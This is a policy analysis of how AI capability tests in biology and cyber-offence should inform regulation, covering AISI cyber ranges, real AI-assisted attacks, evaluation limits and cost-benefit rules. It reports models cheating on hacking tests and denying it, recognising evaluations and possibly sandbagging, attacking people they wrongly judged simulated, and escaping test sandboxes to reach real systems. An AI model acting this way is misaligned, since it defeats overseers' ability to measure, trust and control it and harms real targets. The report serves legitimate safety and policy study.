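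Both models had answered about half the VCT's text questions correctly, more than twice the experts' score, so the gap between answering questions and helping a beginner evidently still exists for some 2026 models. But the trial doesn't fully support Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model materially helps beginners, because it had no internet-only group and could at most show what Beam adds to Kimi K3. Beam also refused dangerous biology requests much more often than Kimi K3 in a separate test, which may partly explain its users' low scores. Anyone who downloads Beam can try to train those refusals away, and Reflection AI can't tighten its safeguards afterwards. The company says it is in the early stages of bench trials for more capable models. Under Righetti's timetable, such trials would have to come before release for open-weight models.

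### What would change people's minds

People who want to wait for documented harm can fairly cite the bench trial. Models that beat virologists on a written test gave beginners no measurable advantage on the complete task, so a ban based on VCT scores in 2025 might well have responded to a false alarm. The trial also supports their demand for evidence of marginal risk. But a repeat with current models could undermine their position. Righetti gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect. On the 2025 baseline of 7%, that would mean about 22% of beginners with models finished the core tasks. Anyone who still opposed all restrictions after such a result could no longer object that written tests are artificial, and would in practice be waiting for an attack.

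Supporters of early action can point to the faster progress with cells, the errors that newer models no longer make, and a trial too small to detect a doubling of the odds. They can also object that beginners are the wrong people to study. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Supporters who base their estimate of the danger on tests should lower it if a much larger trial of current models finds no gain among beginners and a later trial finds a similar result among people with some training. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate would take at least 250 people in each group, over three times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

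The main problem in tying action to test results is where to set the threshold. "Better than experts on the VCT" was a sensible warning sign in early 2025, but leading models have since passed it, including several that anyone can download, so it no longer identifies the more dangerous ones. Passing it can still justify filters and a lab trial. Heavier measures, such as keeping a model off the market, need a threshold based on what people achieve in the lab with the model's help. If later trials show that lab success rises with benchmark scores, regulators could rely more on the benchmark, which is cheaper to run. If trials continue to show no connection, regulators should stop using the benchmark to trigger any measure.

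## What hacking tests show about real-world attacks

Hacking tests are easier to check against real events than biology tests, because attackers already use AI models and leave traces that security companies collect. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) showed that a model could take over a simulated company network by itself. Seven months later, Google reported what its analysts believe was the first real attack that AI ran from start to finish. Nobody has reported harm on the scale that officials feared in April. People disagree about whether the tests exaggerated the danger or the warnings helped prevent it.

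### Two rounds of tests

The AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in two ways. The first was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests a single skill, while real attackers have to chain dozens of steps across many machines. The second test, a cyber range called The Last Ones, tests whether a model can chain steps this way.

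Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's seven incomplete attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average, so much of the improvement came from the three complete runs.

The range was easier to attack than a real target because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But the institute limited how much text the model could process in each attempt, and results were still improving at that limit, so an attacker who paid for more processing might do better.

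In April, Mythos Preview failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. In May, a newer version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts and finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, so a second company had matched Mythos Preview's April result on that range within about a month. Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally able, the newer one would still come out this far ahead on The Last Ones about one time in eight, but its success on Cooling Tower makes luck a less likely explanation.

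The institute also tracks how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. The revision matters for anyone planning defences because it raises the implied growth over a year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold.

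The estimate is rough. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has timed few people on those. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests could no longer measure how good it was. AISI does not know whether the two new models are part of a faster trend or a single jump. The general direction is much less doubtful, since the estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of the earlier models is left out.

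### Warnings within weeks

The first official warning came before the institute published its results. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of some of the largest American banks at short notice. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were defending their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The evidence available to Bessent and Powell came mainly from Anthropic's own tests, in which the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software.

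Authorities in other countries followed quickly. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks on 10 April. The Next Web's *ASIC joins global regulators monitoring Anthropic’s Mythos AI for banking system risks* (2026) reported that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said Mythos could "crack the whole cyber risk world open". By 20 April, Australia's markets regulator was publicly monitoring the model, and Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, had said that no governance framework for such models existed. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed, at Bailey's request, to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities.

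On 15 May Britain's Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA, which regulates financial firms, said in a joint statement that the leading models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. This claim went further than the institute's conclusion, which covered only small, weakly defended networks. The authorities wanted firms to fix flaws faster, manage risks from their suppliers and prepare to recover from attacks, but they wrote in a note at the end that the statement set no new expectations.

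Almost all of this was warning and preparation. Anthropic itself had decided to limit the model to a group of companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software first. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back a public release until officials had "figured everything out". Officials may therefore have put some pressure on the company, but the American government did not formally restrict Anthropic's models until it imposed export controls in June.

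Even a warning can cause problems if officials handle it badly. In Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, Ovais Rehman Shah, a graduate law student at Cornell, notes that the April meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement. If one of the banks later suffers a serious attack, its directors could face a lawsuit for ignoring a warning whose contents nobody can prove. Shah wants regulators to say in advance what sort of finding justifies such a meeting, and to give all attendees a written summary. Stating the criteria in advance would make a warning more like an if-then commitment. The summary would provide a dated claim to check against later events, although Shah would allow it to stay confidential.

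### Attacks on record

Serious misuse was documented before Mythos Preview, starting with the largely automated intrusion that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first known case of attackers with a zero-day exploit that AI had probably helped to develop. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Criminals planned to use this one on many victims at once, but Google's analysts told the maker about the flaw and may have stopped them. The analysts had "high confidence" that AI was involved, based on circumstantial evidence in the style of the code, which included textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score. The exploit was limited, because it only got past a second login check and attackers would still have needed a valid password.

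Later cases caused more damage. In August, attackers used two flaws in PaperCut, a printer management program, against hundreds of organisations. The campaign began four days after the flaws became public, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*. The attackers probably used AI to build and test their exploits and to list targets. They went from initial access to administrator rights within minutes. This part of the attack closely resembles The Last Ones, which also starts with access to a network and ends with control of it.

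In other cases, attackers handed more of the work to AI, though the results are not always known. In one, AI agents planned and carried out a mass theft of login details in under six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reported on three campaigns with autonomous or AI-assisted attacks. The security company Symantec captured the instructions of an agent designed to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*. But Symantec used a decoy that did not run the attacker's tools, so the capture is evidence of intent, not damage.

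The largest scare came in October. On the 21st, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs on an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI. Many people feared that attackers would strike before websites could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

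Google's analysts had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack when eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* reported on their work in September. On 16 November, they said they had seen one. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes how the hackers' system monitored new security fixes, identified the flaws they repaired, and attacked websites that had those flaws. No person had to approve any step. Data on the hackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

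Accounts of this attack differ slightly. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, said that the attackers had used AI to gain unauthorised access to organisations. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, spoke more cautiously of "an attempted break-in", according to Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*. Neither put a figure on the damage. Google's analysts found that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave obvious traces. This makes it more important that the British test did not penalise setting off alarms, since a company that monitors its network closely would have a better chance of stopping such an attack.

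Most of these reports come from companies that sell security services, AI models or both. Google, for instance, recommends AI-run defences and sells models that can run them. Such companies have a reason to make attackers look formidable, but they also see far more attacks than anyone else, and no neutral source publishes a comparable record.

### Good warning or exaggeration?

Some security practitioners told Reuters in May that people were overstating the danger from Mythos. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, called the reaction "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos Moment*. Other critics recalled that OpenAI had treated GPT-2 as too dangerous for a full release in 2019.

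An independent test by the security company XBOW partly supports the sceptics. XBOW called Mythos Preview "a major advance" and found that it missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6. But giving GPT-5.5 more time often worked as well or better for less money, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. This suggests that Mythos Preview added less risk than its lead in the April tests implied, at least once GPT-5.5 existed.

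The number of flaws a model finds can also overstate the danger, because some may be of no use to an attacker. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that the flawed code may never run in practice, an attacker may have no way to reach it, or the flaw may not lead to anything valuable.

Google's count of the flaws that attackers exploited is the best evidence of what happened in real attacks. The averages below come from ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) and Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The row for flaws that were already public is the difference between the first two rows.

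| Exploited flaws, monthly average | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All flaws | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Flaws already public | about 2.5 | about 7 |
| Flaws that Google rates high-risk | 2.3 | 9.4 |

The monthly average of zero-days rose by only about three, although Mythos Preview had made people fear a much larger increase. The rise came largely from August, when Google counted 22, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). The average from January to July must have been only nine or ten a month. Yearly totals already varied before models like Mythos Preview existed, with 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

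Attacks on flaws that were already public nearly tripled. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, says attackers are still mostly exploiting known, unfixed flaws, but faster and on a larger scale (Hindustan Times, *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*). Organisations can do a lot to prevent such attacks by installing fixes promptly, as the British institute advised in April.

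A larger supply of known flaws, rather than more capable attackers, could account for much of the rise. The number of flaws disclosed each month doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and every disclosure gives attackers a hint about where to look. Google's finding that attackers exploited one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026 implies an average of about 7,600 disclosures a month, about 50% more than in January. The number of exploited flaws was about two-thirds higher than in 2025. The counts of exploited flaws are also small enough for one busy group of attackers to change them noticeably.

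Some of the extra disclosures come from defenders who use AI to find flaws, so preparation can also create openings for attackers. For example, an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and attackers were exploiting it within four days of its disclosure. Google describes the exploitation of AI-discovered flaws as an early indicator, not an established trend.

The institute's narrow claim in April, that a model could attack weakly defended networks once it had access, has held up well. By August, attackers were apparently using AI in much this way. If software makers had waited for the PaperCut campaign before using AI to look for flaws, they would have lost about four months. The broader fear of mass attacks through unknown flaws has not come true so far. Little in this record shows that governments should have kept Mythos Preview from everyone, especially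 since a second company's model matched its April result so soon.

### Judging a warning that people heeded

Zero-days may also have increased so little because defenders had the best model first and repaired many of the flaws before attackers could find them. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam gave ITPro two other explanations: either AI is not yet good enough to find many important unknown flaws, or attackers are finding them and nobody has noticed. Povolny thinks the second is less likely. The first is hard to reconcile with the work of the Glasswing companies, which in a few weeks found many thousands of flaws that they estimated to be serious.

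If a warning leads people to prepare and their preparation prevents attacks, the quiet months that follow look just like a false alarm. The better the preparation, the less anyone can learn from the lack of an attack. Suppose someone thinks the danger is equally likely to be small or large, and then six months pass without a major attack. Such a period might be 90% likely if the danger was small, but only 20% likely if it was large and nobody prepared. In that case, the quiet period would raise the probability that the danger was small from 50% to 82%. But if people had prepared well, a quiet period might be 80% likely even if the danger was large, and the probability that it was small would rise only to 53%.

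If no attack follows a warning, sceptics cannot conclude that the warning was unnecessary, because preparation may have prevented the attack. But whoever issued the warning could also take credit for preventing an attack that was never coming. It would help if officials stated what they expected to happen, and by when, both with and without preparation.

The PHP scare illustrates the problem. Mass exploitation may have failed to appear because websites installed the fixes or restricted access in time, or because attackers were less capable than people feared. Hundreds of supposed exploits circulated within days, but most did not work, which supports the second explanation, although successful attacks on decoy servers show that at least some did. The most useful missing figure is the number of real websites still vulnerable on 26 October. If many were vulnerable and attackers left them alone,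 the danger was probably smaller than people feared, but if few were, the emergency measures deserve more of the credit.

Comparing attacks on decoy servers with attacks on repaired systems that run the same software would also help with the wider question. Decoys have no protection by design, so they give a rough idea of what would happen to organisations that ignored a warning. Researchers could also compare products whose makers had early access to Mythos Preview with similar products whose makers did not. That comparison would be imperfect because the Glasswing companies include some of the largest technology firms, which probably had better security to begin with.

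It would also be useful to know whether attackers using other models later look for the flaws that the Glasswing companies repaired. If they do, the repairs probably prevented real attacks. If they almost never do, much of the work may have been unnecessary. One of the flaws that Mythos Preview found, for example, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and might have stayed unnoticed for many more. This is hard to find out at present because public records have no standard way to mark a flaw that AI discovered, and cloud providers often repair such flaws without announcing them.

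AISI estimates that open-weight models reached the hacking ability of the best closed models four to seven months later, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. On that schedule, a model as capable as the April version of Mythos Preview would become available for anyone to download between August and November 2026, though AISI warns that open models may not repeat the recent jump on the same schedule. If the danger was real and holding the model back gave defenders time, attacks on unpatched systems should increase once such a model is available. The 22 zero-days in August might be the start of that increase. If the monthly count falls back to nine or ten for the rest of the year, August was probably an unusual month.

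## How tests miss dangers and who runs them

When a model takes over a simulated network, its testers learn that it can do so under the test's conditions. They learn much less when it fails, because the model may lack the ability, or they may have prompted it badly, stopped it too early or left out a tool it needed. This is a serious problem for any law that lets a company release a model without safeguards if tests find no dangerous abilities.

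### What a clean result is worth

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of a hacking test that greatly underestimated a model's abilities. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. Researchers on another project, Naptime, then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

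Computing time can matter just as much. When AISI estimated in May 2026 how long a task models could complete, it limited them to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), which understated what they could do, according to ARY News. In December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over a much harder simulated network called Zero Energy. Its median run used 73 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Under the May limit, it would almost certainly have failed, and the testers might have concluded that it couldn't do the job.

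A short test can also miss an ability that is real but unreliable. A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time will fail every attempt in a ten-attempt test more often than not, but a criminal who makes a hundred attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

Successful test runs need checking too. AISI tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks, and all five cheated, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Most did not admit it when asked. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cheating. In the Zero Energy test, a network configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than the testers intended. Testers can find problems like these by reading the record of a successful run, but to show that a failure was misleading, they have to find an approach that works, and they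 may not know of one.

The experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research also concluded that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and that the worst behaviour found in a test is normally only a lower bound on what the model could do. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

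Barnett and Thiergart go further and argue that tests cannot establish an upper limit on a model's abilities. They are right, but a regulator worried about misuse doesn't need one. As they accept, testers only have to be better than the attackers at getting dangerous help out of the model. If skilled testers with a large budget and no safeguards in their way try for a month and fail, a small gang will probably fail too. That reasoning is much weaker against a hostile state. It is also weak once a company has published the model's weights, because attackers then have the same access as the testers and no deadline.

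### The assumptions behind rules based on tests

In an earlier paper, Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024), the two researchers, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, listed what has to be true before a clean result can show that a model is safe. For a model that already exists, there are three assumptions:

1. The testers have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause serious harm.
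2. A model that fails the stand-in task would also fail the real one.
3. The testers have drawn out the model's abilities adequately.

They thought testers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse, with a lot of effort. They saw no clear way to justify them for a model that acts harmfully on its own, since it might find methods that no person would think of.

Predicting the abilities of future models requires seven more assumptions. The most important are that warning signs appear before the dangerous ability does, and that the gap is long enough for testers to notice the signs. Developers' safety plans relied on such a gap in 2024, but Barnett and Thiergart saw no good evidence for it.

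The assumptions about prediction have weakened most since then. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the test, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in every run it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. A regulator waiting for occasional successes as a warning would not have seen them in these three models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

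In biology, the second assumption no longer helps developers, because the leading models have stopped failing the written tests.

Barnett and Thiergart proposed that developers publish their assumptions, justify them, and let outside experts review the justifications. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does some of this. It presents its argument on loss of control as a series of claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the company has considered the threats sufficiently. It also lists ways it might be wrong, such as hidden capabilities being stronger than Anthropic believes or abilities changing suddenly as models grow.

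The second half of their proposal is far more demanding, saying that development of a high-risk system should stop if the developer cannot justify its assumptions. They acknowledge that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions, so in practice the rule would be strongly precautionary. A government could take the milder view that a poorly supported clean result proves neither safety nor danger.

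### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart mainly discussed what a model might do with this ability. By the end of 2026, it was a routine problem for testers. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had already concluded that its tests of a Claude 4.6 model could not provide reliable evidence of how well the model's aims matched its developer's, because the model so often said it thought it was in a test.

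In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). That figure doesn't show how often the model decided that it was in a test, or whether it then behaved differently.

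Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to behaviour. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that it had done so in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

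Without that information, an improvement is hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in tests than Anthropic's earlier Mythos 5, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The models may have been trained better, or they may have behaved well because they recognised the test. A regulator who had to approve a model because of its good conduct would need to know which explanation is correct.

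Tests of a model's behavior can produce false alarms as well as miss dangers. A model that knows it is being tested can behave worse than it would in real use because it thinks nothing it does is real. According to the Ukrainian report *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, by РБК-Украина, OpenAI found that models which reasoned more about how they were being tested followed warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases.

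Bad conduct in a test still matters when the model thinks its targets are simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to rerun a test in which Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count such conduct as important evidence, because a model that wrongly decides that real people are simulated could make the same mistake after release.

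Demonstrations of ability are much less vulnerable to this problem. A learner driver who knows that an examiner is in the car may drive more carefully than usual, but that knowledge doesn't give them the ability to park. Similarly, a model that takes over a simulated network has the skill to do it, whether or not it recognised the simulation. Awareness of being tested does add to the doubts about clean results, because a model that fails a test of ability may have held back on purpose.

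### When the test is the incident

During hacking tests, models from Anthropic and OpenAI acted against real people and organisations outside the tests. These cases came to light in the summer of 2026. AISI ran one of the tests in late July and knew of no real-world harm from it.

A controlled test can therefore become an incident itself, and the conditions that make it informative add to the danger. AISI had switched off some safeguards to find the limits of what the models could do, and had given them internet access because a real attacker would have it. It had not explicitly told them what not to do online, according to Out-Law News' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. The testers had not foreseen what followed, which also counts against assuming that testers have thought of every way a model could cause harm.

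AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. It explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing only at the end of September, after it had tightened control of internet access, begun to monitor tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. These changes are sensible, but tighter control of internet access may also make a test less like a real attack and so more likely to miss a danger.

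The pause is a problem for a law that requires a government test before release. If the tester has to stop for two months, the model's release is either delayed or goes ahead without the test. The law should specify which, because otherwise officials will have to decide under pressure from a company that is losing money every week.

### Who produces the evidence

Developers run most of the tests on their own models, and they have reasons both to understate and to overstate the danger. A dangerous result can delay a release or require costly safeguards, which encourages them to test gently and to read a borderline score as safe. But a reputation for building frighteningly powerful models is good publicity. After Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their incidents, some commentators wondered whether the disclosures were a stunt. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* points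 out that this charge is harder to make against a government institute, which reported much the same behaviour days later.

A company's results can be accurate despite these incentives, but a clean result deserves less trust than a demonstrated flaw or a completed attack. Outsiders can check the flaw or the attack, while a clean result may depend on how hard the company looked for problems.

Companies also decide what their test results mean. In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Days later, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross its threshold for this kind of risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, argues that Anthropic could not be confident of that after METR's estimate. METR's figure concerned a different internal model, but Mowshowitz considers the two reasonably close in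 ability. He also wants Anthropic to explain what result would have crossed its next threshold for biological weapons. If a company doesn't say this in advance, outsiders can't tell whether it followed its own rule.

A government institute has no model to sell, and AISI has published embarrassing findings about its own work as well as the companies'. But AISI still depends heavily on the developers. Inc. Russia reports that AISI's leaders warned the British prime minister in a letter on 30 November that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. Public bodies may therefore learn of a dangerous ability late. The letter also relied considerably on the developers' own assessments. A government may also be reluctant to report badly on companies whose investment it wants, although nothing suggests that this has affected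 AISI's results.

Hiring an outside firm doesn't guarantee independent evidence. A mistake in an environment provided by the private firm Irregular let Anthropic's models reach the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. OpenAI said the same type of breakout had happened when Irregular tested its models, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). If two companies use the same contractor, one hidden fault could invalidate clean results for both.

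Assessors who work inside a company can see more. Anthropic committed to such access in September, and OpenAI has announced that it will also allow some form of embedded evaluators, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197*. The value of this access depends on its terms, above all whether the company can edit a report, delay it or restrict what the assessors examine.

Working with outsiders has already helped Anthropic find an incident it had missed. The company had searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. While assembling transcripts to share with METR in August, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth case from January, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains. A much larger search, which began with 481 million transcripts, found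 no others as serious.

Some restrictions on assessors would do more harm than others. A company can remove a trade secret from a report without changing its conclusion. A delay may do more damage, because a finding that comes out after a model's release can't affect the decision to release it. A narrow scope could do even more, because assessors can hardly report on something they never got to examine. Embedded assessors work inside a company only with its permission, which puts them in a weaker position than bank examiners, who work for the state and have a legal right to be there.

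### What a regulator should ask for

Before a test result decides what a company may do, a regulator should be able to say exactly what the result rules in or out. This requires more than a score:

- **The claim.** The developer should name the attacker it has in mind and that attacker's skills, tools and budget. "A small gang could not use this model to shut down a hospital" is a claim that someone can test, while "the model is safe" is not.
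- **The effort.** A clean result should come with the number of attempts, the computing time and the tools that the model had. If performance was still rising when the testers stopped, they have not found a limit. Cost is often a poor excuse for stopping early, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168.
- **The test's power to detect.** Testers should try the same method on a model that they know has the ability. Suppose they think it equally likely that a new model has the ability or lacks it. If their method catches only 40% of capable models, a clean result lowers the probability of danger from 50% to about 38%. If it catches 95%, the probability falls to about 5%.
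- **The record.** Someone other than the developer should read the transcripts, to see whether successes were genuine and whether failures looked deliberate.
- **An expiry date.** A clean result should lapse when attackers get better tools to combine with the model, even if the model itself stays the same.

Claims about how a model behaves also need evidence from outside the test. OpenAI now combines fixed tests with observation of models in use and with AI agents that deliberately look for bad behaviour. Together, these methods are a better basis for a decision than any one alone. Observation in use comes too late to justify the first release to anyone, but it can justify the next stage of a staged release.

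A regulator also needs the power to obtain the model and the records, and outside assessors need the right to say publicly when a company refuses a request. In Britain, AISI plans to publish draft standards within weeks on monitoring advanced models, openness about automated research, and managing risk, but developers will be free to ignore them.

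## How much evidence justifies how much action

Even a well-run test only changes the probability that a model is dangerous. Whether a government should act on that probability also depends on how much harm a dangerous model would do, how much of the harm a given measure would prevent, and what the measure would cost. A simple rule combines these. A government should act when

(probability that the danger is real) × (added yearly chance of catastrophe if it is) × (loss in a catastrophe) × (share of the risk that the measure removes)

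is greater than the yearly cost of acting. The second factor reflects the model's marginal risk.

### One test result, two measures

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that one new model in ten is dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test would flag 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 270 of the 900 safe ones. A flagged model would therefore have a 25% chance of being dangerous (90 in 360), compared with about 1.6% for a model that passes (10 in 640).

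A flag from a test that catches 90% of dangerous models is weaker evidence than most people would expect, because safe models are much more common and produce most of the flags. Catching every dangerous model would raise the probability that a flagged model is dangerous from 25% to only 27%, but cutting the share of safe models flagged from 30% to 5% would raise it to 67%. A second flag from an equally good, independent test would raise the original 25% to 50%. Two tests with the same weakness, such as using simulated networks without defenders, are not independent, so the second flag would add less.

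Suppose a dangerous model adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a $500 billion loss. The expected loss is then $1 billion a year from a dangerous model and $250 million a year from a flagged one. A regulator could require a safeguard that blocks attackers but lets defenders keep working, which would cost $50 million a year and remove 80% of the risk. Withdrawing the model would cost $2 billion a year and remove only 25% of the risk on balance, because people who use the model to repair software would lose it too.

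| Measure | Yearly cost | Expected loss prevented, if a catastrophe costs $500 billion | The same, if it costs $20 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguard on a flagged model | $50 million | $200 million | $8 billion |
| Withdrawal of a flagged model | $2 billion | $62.5 million | $2.5 billion |
| Safeguard on a model that passed | $50 million | $12.5 million | $500 million |

If the loss were $500 billion, the same flag would justify the safeguard but not the withdrawal. A better test would not change this, because even if the regulator were certain the model was dangerous, withdrawing it would prevent only $250 million of expected loss a year at a cost of $2 billion.

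With a $20 trillion loss, withdrawal is also worth its cost under the rule, which compares each measure with doing nothing. But the safeguard is still much better value, and once it is in place, $2 billion of the $10 billion expected loss remains. A withdrawal that removed a quarter of that would prevent $500 million a year at a cost of $2 billion. Withdrawal would make sense mainly if the safeguard failed, for instance because somebody had found a reliable jailbreak.

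The test is still useful, mostly because it lets the regulator leave the safeguard off models that pass. Without a test, the regulator facing a $500 billion loss should put the safeguard on every model, since it would prevent an average of $80 million in losses per model and cost $50 million. Leaving it off the 64% of models that pass raises the average net benefit from $30 million to $54 million per model. The regulator should therefore be willing to pay up to $24 million to test each model, many times the $1.9 million that the largest biology trial cost.

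Once the loss exceeds $2 trillion, the safeguard is worth its cost even on a model that passed the test. The best argument for strong precaution is that if a catastrophe would be bad enough, passing an imperfect test does not justify leaving out a cheap safeguard. This argument is much weaker for expensive measures.

### The value of waiting to learn

The rule treats the decision as one that a government makes once, with whatever it knows today. Often it can wait and learn more. Suppose that a developer wants to publish the weights of a flagged model, which nobody could then recall. Over ten years, the release would bring $10 billion in benefits if the model is safe and do $24 billion in net harm if it is dangerous, spread evenly over the years. (These numbers are invented too, and ignore interest.) With a 25% probability of danger, the options are worth:

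- **Release now:** 75% of $10 billion minus 25% of $24 billion, or $1.5 billion.
- **Wait a year for a trial that settles the question, then release only a safe model:** 75% of $9 billion, or $6.75 billion.
- **Wait a year, learn nothing and release anyway:** $1.35 billion.

Waiting for the trial is worth more than four times as much as releasing now, even though releasing now has a positive expected value and would pass a simple comparison of costs and benefits. Even if the trial had one chance in ten of settling the question, waiting would be worth $1.89 billion, because in this example a year's delay costs little and a dangerous release costs a great deal.

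In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher worked out this idea for the development of wild land. People who leave a valley wild can still build on it later, but building destroys the wilderness permanently. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The OECD defines the "quasi-option value" of waiting as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

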